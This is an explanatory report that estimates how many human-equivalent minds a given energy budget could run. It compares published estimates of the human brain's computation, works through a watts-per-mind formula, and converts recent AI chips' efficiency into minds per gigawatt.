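# How many human-equivalent minds a given energy budget could run

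## What is being counted, and the formula behind every count

The number of human-equivalent minds an energy budget could run is the available power divided by the power one mind would need. Neuroscientists, physicists and AI forecasters have published versions of this calculation for at least two decades, some to find out whether machine intelligence is feasible at all and others to estimate how much labor the AI industry's data centers could supply. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that the hardware used to train one model could later run "millions of instances" of it.

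The answers differ by a factor of several hundred billion. The physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts), a claim that *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) quotes and disputes. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) scales up the power draw of a detailed simulation of mouse cortex, and *You're a Dim Bulb* (Zimmer, 2006) repeats an estimate by the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reaches a far higher count than these by comparing AI chips with an estimate of the brain's processing rate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the amount of text that OpenAI's models process with the amount a person processes in a working day, and Wccftech's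 *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports how many AI agents a megawatt of recent hardware can run at once.

| Count | What stands for one mind | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss, in Sandberg | The mind's storage and processing capability | 0.0001 | 10 trillion |
| Stiefel and Coggan | A detailed simulation, far slower than life | 0.37 | 2.7 billion |
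| Boahen, in Zimmer | 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second | 1 | 1 billion |
| Sharma | 10¹⁶ operations per second | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Epoch AI | A person's daily work, on tasks AI can do | about 13 million | about 77 |
| Wccftech | One running AI agent | 61 million | 16 |

This report converted the figures to common units by dividing a billion watts by the watts per mind, or the reverse. The Epoch AI row also required converting chips to watts, since its 7 million workers run on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,100 watts each. At that rate, 480,000 of them need about 0.54 gigawatts. Calculations for hardware near the physical limits of computing give even higher counts, in the billions and beyond.

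### Units

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, so a 20-watt bulb uses 1,200 joules a minute. The kilowatt-hour on a household bill is an amount of energy, equal to 3.6 million joules, as Lehigh University's *Electricity, Energy Quantities, and Power Units* explains. A mind that keeps running needs a continuous flow of energy, so the counts start from watts.

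A gigawatt is a billion watts, the output of about 1.9 million solar panels according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?*. It would supply nearly 800,000 average American homes, based on Epoch AI's comparison of 1.9 gigawatts with 1.5 million homes. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips use over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as New York City, which implies that the city uses about five gigawatts.

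Chips' work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers with fractional parts, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A person doing one every second would need about 32,000 years to finish a trillion. Energy efficiency is the number of FLOP a machine performs per joule of electricity, which equals FLOP/s per watt. The Titan X, a graphics card on the market when Sandberg wrote, reached 6.2 trillion FLOP/s on 250 watts, or about 25 billion FLOP per joule. Sharma assumes a trillion FLOP per joule for AI hardware in 2026.

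Chips seldom work at their advertised peak, partly because they have to wait for data from memory. Utilization is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for chips that run finished models. Data centers also use power outside their computers, mostly for cooling and power conversion. Facility overhead, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the total power a data center draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. Sharma gives 1.2 to 1.5 as typical. At a PUE of 1.25, a fifth of the total power doesn't reach the computers.

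Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

### The formula

With these units, nearly every count takes the same form:

minds = (power × share used for AI × FLOP per joule) ÷ (facility overhead × FLOP/s per mind)

The numerator converts watts into operations per second. The denominator accounts for the data center's overhead power and the operations per second one mind needs. FLOP per joule here means the sustained figure, which is peak efficiency multiplied by utilization. The share is one for minds per gigawatt, since the whole gigawatt goes to AI, but might be a few percent for a national grid.

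One gigawatt used entirely for AI could run 80,000 minds if the computers achieve 10¹² FLOP per joule, the overhead factor is 1.25 and one mind needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. After overhead, 800 million watts reach the computers, which perform 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Each mind's share of the gigawatt is 12,500 watts, about as much as eight portable heaters draw.

It is easy to count the same loss twice. If the figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule already allows for cooling, the calculation should leave out the overhead, and the answer is 100,000. Sharma chose that figure, which is well below the chips' peak, to cover cooling, data movement and poor utilization. But the paper's estimate of what the world's data centers could compute in 2024 also divides by an overhead of 1.3. This mistake lowers the estimate by about 23%, which is small compared with the tenfold uncertainty in either direction that Sharma gives for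 the brain figure. The paper's planetary totals correctly leave the overhead out, as does the 100,000 in the table above. Applying utilization twice would cause a much larger error. With Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30%, the count would be 3 to 20 times too low.

The hardware term alone explains the difference between Boahen's estimate and Sharma's. Both put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, if one synaptic event counts as one FLOP. Boahen's gigawatt per mind therefore implies 10⁷ operations per joule. Sharma's efficiency is 100,000 times higher, so the same gigawatt runs 100,000 minds instead of one. Krauss's figure instead implies a high operation count. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, the average Sandberg gives for computers of the time, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain. Sandberg says that assuming an operation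 count and then working out the energy required "will give you any answer you want". That is a little harsh, since chip efficiency can be measured, but it is fair about the last term, FLOP/s per mind, which depends on what "human-equivalent" means.

### Three meanings of "human-equivalent"

**Computing as much as a brain.** In this sense, a machine counts as one mind when its FLOP/s match an estimate of the brain's processing rate, whether or not it runs software that can think. Only the last term of the formula depends on neuroscience, and the efficiency is whatever AI chips achieve on their ordinary work. Sharma gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain, but treats the result as a rough yardstick and denies that that much hardware would reproduce a human mind.

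**Simulating a brain.** In this count, FLOP/s per mind is the computing rate required to reproduce the activity of a brain's neurons at a chosen level of detail. The efficiency term also changes, because the simulation may run on different hardware. Stiefel and Coggan start from the Swiss Blue Brain Project's simulation of 10 million neurons, which used 270 kilowatts, and multiply by 10,000 to reach a human brain. That gives 1.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 2.7 gigawatts. Their count requires about 1,500 times more FLOP/s per mind than Sharma's, on hardware that performs about 185 times fewer FLOP per joule (own arithmetic). Together, these differences reduce the number of minds per gigawatt from Sharma's 100,000 to 0.37.

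The count also depends on speed. The simulation took more than eight hours to cover one second of biological time, about 30,000 times slower than real time. Counting minds that think at human speed would require multiplying the FLOP/s per mind by that factor as well, assuming more hardware could make the simulation that fast.

**Doing a person's work.** This count replaces the brain's computation with the computation an AI system uses to do one person's daily work, which is tokens per day multiplied by FLOP per token. Epoch AI calls an AI doing that much work a digital worker, and counts only tasks that AI can already do. It estimates that OpenAI's hardware for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, after accounting for utilization. That would support an estimated 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Each worker would use about 1.7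 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, averaged over 24 hours (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI also divides the same hardware by a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and gets about 100,000 workers. So with power, chips and overhead all held fixed, the change of meaning alone multiplies the count by about 70. (Epoch AI puts the gap at around 500 times, which its own two figures do not bear out.)

Counts of concurrent agents are loosely related to the work-based count. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model that plans and acts over many steps. According to NVIDIA, the sessions in the benchmark behind the 61 million figure are prerecorded coding jobs, and the hardware must meet set targets for response speed. Memory often limits how many sessions fit on a chip, so these counts can leave out FLOP/s per mind. They also don't specify how much work each session does, so one session can't be treated as one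 worker.

### The brain's own power

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure Wang (2026) repeats in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* That is about 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Some estimates are lower. Stiefel and Coggan use 12 watts, and an expert Zimmer consulted estimated 10 to 15. A factor of two matters little in this subject. At 20 watts per brain, one gigawatt could power 50 million brains, and the brains of all 8.1 billion people use about 160 gigawatts, some thirty times the consumption of New York City.

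A brain needs a body to run and uses 20% to 25% of the body's energy intake. A whole person therefore uses 80 to 100 watts, and a gigawatt could support 10 million people or slightly more. The body uses four or five times as much power as the brain, a ratio comparable to a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses.

Neither wattage shows how much power a machine would need. Most of the brain's power does not go to computing in any narrow sense: Levy and Calvert, in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, assign only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. A machine might also reach the same result by a different route. Sandberg notes that a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs an hour. Even a machine that imitates neurons can take shortcuts,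 since one standard model of a neuron takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond and a simplified one takes 13. In his view, the brain's 20 watts proves only that a system this efficient can exist. Other systems could need far less power, or far more, for the same mental tasks.

Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but hold that it must carry out the same amount of computation, and that clever algorithms cannot reduce this amount. That requirement now looks wrong for single tasks. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The total is between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in the hour, so the model uses 6 to 360 times less computation (own arithmetic). Stiefel and Coggan could still be right about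 the full range of what people do, and they explicitly exclude success in limited domains as evidence.

### Running all week

A mind running on a machine can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one mind running continuously supplies the hours of 4.2 employees. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses this conversion to equate 1.9 billion agents running nonstop with 8 billion full-time workers. The conversion compares only hours, though an agent may work faster than a person or do worse work.

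The brain's power draw hardly falls outside working hours. Hard mental effort adds only about 5% to the brain's resting energy use, according to research described in Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), and *The restless brain* gives a similar figure. Dividing a worker's energy use for the whole week by 40 working hours gives 84 watts for the brain and around 400 watts for the body (own arithmetic).

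The factor of 4.2 does not apply to every count. Epoch AI's count of digital workers already includes a factor of 3, because it divides 24 hours of machine output by one eight-hour human day, so only the factor of 1.4 for weekends remains to be applied. Agents also spend time waiting. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports from a study by Anthropic of its own staff that an interactive session with its model Claude is idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. At that rate, a session left open all week would be active for about 34 hours, fewer than the employee works. The chips can serve other sessions in the meantime, so idle time reduces a count of open sessions much more than a count based on what the hardware can process.

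## How much computation a human brain performs

The last term in the formula, FLOP/s per mind, is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI uses 10¹⁵ and Sharma uses 10¹⁶, a difference that changes the number of minds tenfold. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) examines the question in much more detail. Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when AI might match people at various tasks. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, supplied some of the arguments that prompted the project.

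Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. Only inputs and outputs matter, so a machine could meet this standard without being conscious or working like a brain. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and that the tasks are unlikely (under 10%) to require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. If hardware performs a trillion FLOP per joule, as Sharma assumes, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 1,000 watts, and a gigawatt could run a million of them. A mind that needs 10²¹ FLOP/s would use the whole gigawatt (own arithmetic).

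The million-fold gap between those two figures fairly reflects the evidence. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. He suspects that the people he interviewed leaned toward low figures. He tried four methods: adding up the brain's signals, comparing parts of the brain with artificial systems, working out how much computation the brain's energy could support, and looking at how much information the brain moves around. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he writes that he puts the most weight on the first method.

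### Counting signals at synapses

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a long fiber, the axon, to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, that neuron fires too. Carlsmith counts the computation needed for this signaling between cells and leaves out most of what happens inside them. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends.

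The basic estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, rounded here to 100 billion. Most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The total is uncertain partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

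He uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The experts he spoke to tended to use 1 to 10, and many older estimates use a rate closer to 100. He prefers the low range because spikes use energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire 0.16 times a second on average, or 0.94 times on assumptions that understate the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings from live animals often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

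Together, the two ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. The lowest estimate for modeling each arrival is one FLOP, which adds a fixed amount, the synapse's weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP. That covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for whatever else the one-FLOP model misses.

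- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The high figure is 10,000 times the low one. The synapse count contributes a factor of 10, the firing rate another 10, and the FLOP per spike 100. Even perfect measurements of the synapse count and firing rate would leave a hundredfold range. Narrowing it further would require finding out which details of a synapse matter to thinking. The midpoint of the full range on a logarithmic scale is 10¹⁵, which is also his headline figure.

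The formula assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving, and this assumption matters more than any of the formula's inputs. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step, which means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second with one-millisecond steps. At one FLOP per update, the low end of this estimate equals the top of Carlsmith's range. He leaves out the idle steps because in simple models nothing changes at a synapse between spikes, but he accepts that if this is wrong, the estimate could rise by a few orders of magnitude.

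The same inputs cast doubt on Boahen's estimate of one mind per gigawatt, which assumes 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, neurons would have to fire 10 to 100 times a second on average, and by Lennie's calculation the body could not supply enough energy for most of those rates. If a mind instead needs Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second, the same gigawatt would run 10 to 1,000 minds (own arithmetic).

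### What neurons, learning and glia add

A full estimate also has to include the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a model neuron typically updates its state at least a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives at most about one spike a second, which offsets the difference in numbers. The simplest units in AI systems need about one FLOP per firing decision. At 100 decisions a second for each of 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10¹³ FLOP/s. The simplified neuron model that takes 13 FLOP per millisecond raises the total to about 10¹⁵, and the standard Hodgkin-Huxley model, which takes 1,200, raises it to about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith's best guess is that the Hodgkin-Huxley model includes more detail than any task needs, so he uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s here as well.

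All these models treat a neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, branching arms that can combine inputs in complicated ways and even produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked 5 to 10 times as often as the cell body. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

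Amodei argued that processing in dendrites adds little computation. For example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 FLOP to sum them and perhaps 10 more to turn the sum into an output, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among 10 dendrites, each dendrite sums 100 inputs and applies a 10-FLOP step of its own, so the dendrites take 1,100 FLOP. The cell body takes another 20 to sum their results and produce the output, which brings the total to 1,120, or 11% more. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these steps than it has inputs, so even in the extreme case the computation rises only about elevenfold.

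That works if the model processes every input at every time-step, but Carlsmith's budget counts only the spikes that arrive. A thousand inputs that each fire once a second deliver an average of one spike per millisecond, and he allows as little as one FLOP for each spike. He acknowledges that if the dendritic steps have to run every millisecond whether or not a spike arrives, a hundred of them per neuron could multiply the budget by 100 or more.

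The main evidence for a much higher figure came from Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020. They trained a neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron would respond to its inputs, and they needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith estimates that the seven-layer network takes about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond. Each step counts as two FLOP, so one neuron takes 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and 10¹¹ neurons take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

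He doesn't give this much weight. The work was new and unpublished, the researchers thought a smaller network might be enough, and they were aiming for very precise predictions of voltage and spike timing, perhaps more precise than any task requires. The argument for treating a neuron as a deep network also has a gap, because a neuron that takes a lot of computation to predict may still be doing something simple, just as a hurricane may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

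The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows which rule the brain uses. Classic candidates strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, which takes roughly 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train AI systems, about doubles the computation needed to run a network. A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a simple synapse. Physical rewiring adds little because it is slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which again stays within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The neuroscientist Konrad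 Kording told him that the brain may also be tuning its ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out of a cell. There are considerably more ion channels than synapses, so covering them would raise the estimate.

Glia, the brain's other cells, probably matter less to the total. Biologists once thought they outnumbered neurons ten to one, but newer counts put the ratio at about one to one. If a glial cell needed as much computation as a neuron, the estimate of the brain's computation would at most double, which is a small change compared with the range of estimates. Glia do seem to process some information. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes detect when the fish's current actions aren't working and trigger a change in behavior. But by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which makes it unlikely that glia do most of the brain's computing.

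The brain has several other ways to signal. Neurons release larger molecules that drift slowly to whole groups of cells, and it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to leave out of the estimate, since a model may have to update them every millisecond. At that rate, they would have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to add little to the total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor, which is weak evidence.

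Counting synapses could also overestimate the brain's computation. Nvidia's V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Similarly, someone who didn't know how the chip worked and counted one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ it actually performs. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can describe most of the activity, so a model may not need to track each neuron. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

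Research on small nervous systems is a reason to be cautious about both high and low estimates. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, so the failure isn't evidence for a high FLOP/s figure, but it does show how little we can learn about what neurons are doing from a wiring diagram and a cell count.

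### Comparing parts of the brain with machines

Another approach starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, rather than from cells. It measures the machine's FLOP/s and scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated it as a detector of edges and motion, and in robot vision programs each detection took about 100 calculations. With a million fibers in the optic nerve and ten detections a second for each, the retina performs the equivalent of a billion calculations a second. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, to get 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain.

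The retina estimate can also be scaled by number of neurons or synapses. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Across all the measures Carlsmith considers, scaling up Moravec's retina estimate gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. Two newer neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina imply far more, with 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina and so 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

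These figures for the retina differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. This seems to be largely because Moravec estimated the computation needed for some of what the retina does, while the networks reproduce the signals it sends. His estimate omits other functions, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. The networks may use more computation than necessary, since nobody has shown that they need to be so large, and Carlsmith was unsure how their computation would grow from a few cells to a million. He treats the network figures as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

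Carlsmith's other comparison uses the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about a billion FLOP per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses how much more computation the classifier would need to be as reliable as a person, and what share of the visual cortex does this kind of work. His middle guesses are 100 times more computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those shares of neurons gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low and high guesses widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

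That agrees well with the synapse count, but the agreement means little because it rests on guesses he calls "very made-up". The share of the cortex may not even be a meaningful quantity. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

Comparing whole tasks avoids having to estimate what share of the brain a task uses. GPT-5 does software tasks with 6 to 360 times less computation than a brain would use at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is better evidence than the image classifier because people do software tasks for a living. But it covers only tasks that AI can already do, and the tasks it can't do might need more computation.

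### What the brain's energy and wiring allow

Carlsmith derives the upper figure from the brain's power use. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. On 20 watts at body temperature, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A standard operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the same power could perform about 10²¹ operations a second.

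This isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain may not compute with anything like standard operations, and in theory a machine can do almost any computation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still finds the limit persuasive because the brain's parts are so far from such efficiency. A single spike dissipates more than ten billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser, was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do as much as one FLOP does. That would put the requirement below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Levy and Calvert found that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts. An energy budget 200 times smaller would lower the 10²¹ figure to about 5 × 10¹⁸ (own arithmetic), though only for the cortex and only for what they count as computation.

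The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information. A computer's speed depends on both communication and calculation, so a machine that matches the brain at moving information might also match it at calculating. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ bytes a second over long distances. The V100 does better on both, with 10¹² bytes a second to its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the brain compares no better with the V100 in calculation than in communication, the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

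The research group AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a standard measure of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large random network. It treated each synapse as a link and each spike arriving there as one crossing, which gives about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as Carlsmith reports.

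This estimate mostly depends on the synapse count, though it looks independent. AI Impacts counts the same spikes at the same synapses but assigns each one 500 to 600 FLOP, where Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100. Its multiplier reflects how engineers balanced computation and communication in eight supercomputers, and that balance has changed over time. It isn't clear why the brain would have evolved the same balance.

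### Rival figures

Most older estimates also multiply synapses by a firing rate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed in 1999 that 100 trillion connections each perform 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ in total. Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 would cut that to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ (own arithmetic). In 2005 Kurzweil also gave an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for simulating a particular personality, which allows 1,000 calculations per spike to cover what dendrites do. Carlsmith lists nine estimates based on synapse counts and firing rates, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ in various units, and notes that they differ mainly in the values they use for these inputs. Because the estimates share a method, their rough agreement is poor evidence that the method is sound.

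In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed for whole brain emulation, a stricter standard than Carlsmith's because the software has to copy a brain's structure. Their estimates range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules.

At the low end, Steven Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses and narrows it to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ a second. He treats the brain's computation as the most an AGI would need, so a better method would only lower the figure. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which almost reaches his bound.

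A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted 10¹⁴ as the better median for synaptic spikes, but objected that these operations are highly sparse and that graphics chips handle sparse operations very differently from a brain. Only a small fraction of synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond. If a chip has to process the idle ones too, the computation required rises back toward 10¹⁷ or more, as it does in simulations that update every synapse at every step. This is a serious objection to running a copy of the brain's circuits on a gaming card, but it applies less to an AI that does the same tasks with dense arithmetic that suits the chip, and that kind of AI is enough for Byrnes's conclusion.

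The table converts the estimates at a fixed trillion FLOP per joule, so only the brain figure varies (own arithmetic).

| Estimate | FLOP/s per mind | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 100 |
| Moravec, retina scaled up by size | 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 100 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Carlsmith, synapse count | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10,000 to 100 million | 10 to 100,000 |
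| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,300 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 300,000 |
| Networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10 to 100,000 | 10,000 to 100 million |
| Beniaguev's neuron network, scaled up | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.5 | 2 billion |

### Whether FLOP/s is the right unit

An obvious objection to every row is that a brain doesn't perform FLOP. It has no clock, its signals are noisy and partly analog, and it stores memories in the same place it computes. On this view, FLOP/s is the wrong unit for measuring what a brain does.

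The bridge is Carlsmith's own example, and he agrees that the steel bridge has no brick equivalent. He distinguishes four things that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain, and finds problems with all of them. He instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and takes no position on whether the brain does anything resembling arithmetic. Similarly, someone could study the steel bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough to build a second one, without supposing that the first contains any. Fewer FLOP/s than he estimates might also be enough, just as a better design could use fewer bricks.

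This reply answers the objection as stated. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one mind, then a million minds per gigawatt is a minimum at Sharma's efficiency, and better software could raise the number. But the minimum holds only if FLOP/s are the limiting resource. Carlsmith assumes enough memory and fast enough data transfer, though he says these are often the real bottleneck in practice. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time-step.

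Carlsmith's figures for the V100 show that memory could limit the number of minds far more than processing speed does. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten of these chips could run it on 3,000 watts, so a gigawatt would support about 330,000 minds. But each chip holds only about 30 billion bytes. Storing a brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at one byte each would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 chips, which draw 0.9 to 9 megawatts. A gigawatt would then support only about 110 to 1,100 minds (own arithmetic, without facility overhead).

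## A gigawatt of today's AI chips measured against the brain

The V100 is an old chip. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips performs about 25 times as many operations a second on four times the power, and Nvidia now ships Blackwell's successor, Rubin. Redoing the count for these newer chips requires each chip's advertised speed and power, plus an estimate of how much of that speed it reaches in a real data center, which is harder to work out.

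### Peak speed at 16, 8 and 4 bits

A computer stores each number as a string of bits, and a longer string gives more precision. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

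Manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which includes operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. On Blackwell this usually doubles the figure. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) says that nobody used the feature on Nvidia's earlier chips, because it meant cutting connections out of a model and retraining it. The "dense" speed, at which the chip carries out every operation, is a better starting point.

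NVIDIA lists a sparse speed of 10 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for a module with two Blackwell chips. Halving that for a single chip, and again to convert from sparse to dense, gives 2.5 quadrillion. Each chip draws 1,200 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, so it performs 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule. The table lists this ratio for other chips and precisions, in trillions of FLOP per joule (own arithmetic).

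| Chip | Watts | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 1,800 to 2,300 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 15 to 19 |
| Google Ironwood | about 1,200 | not given | 3.8 | no 4-bit mode |

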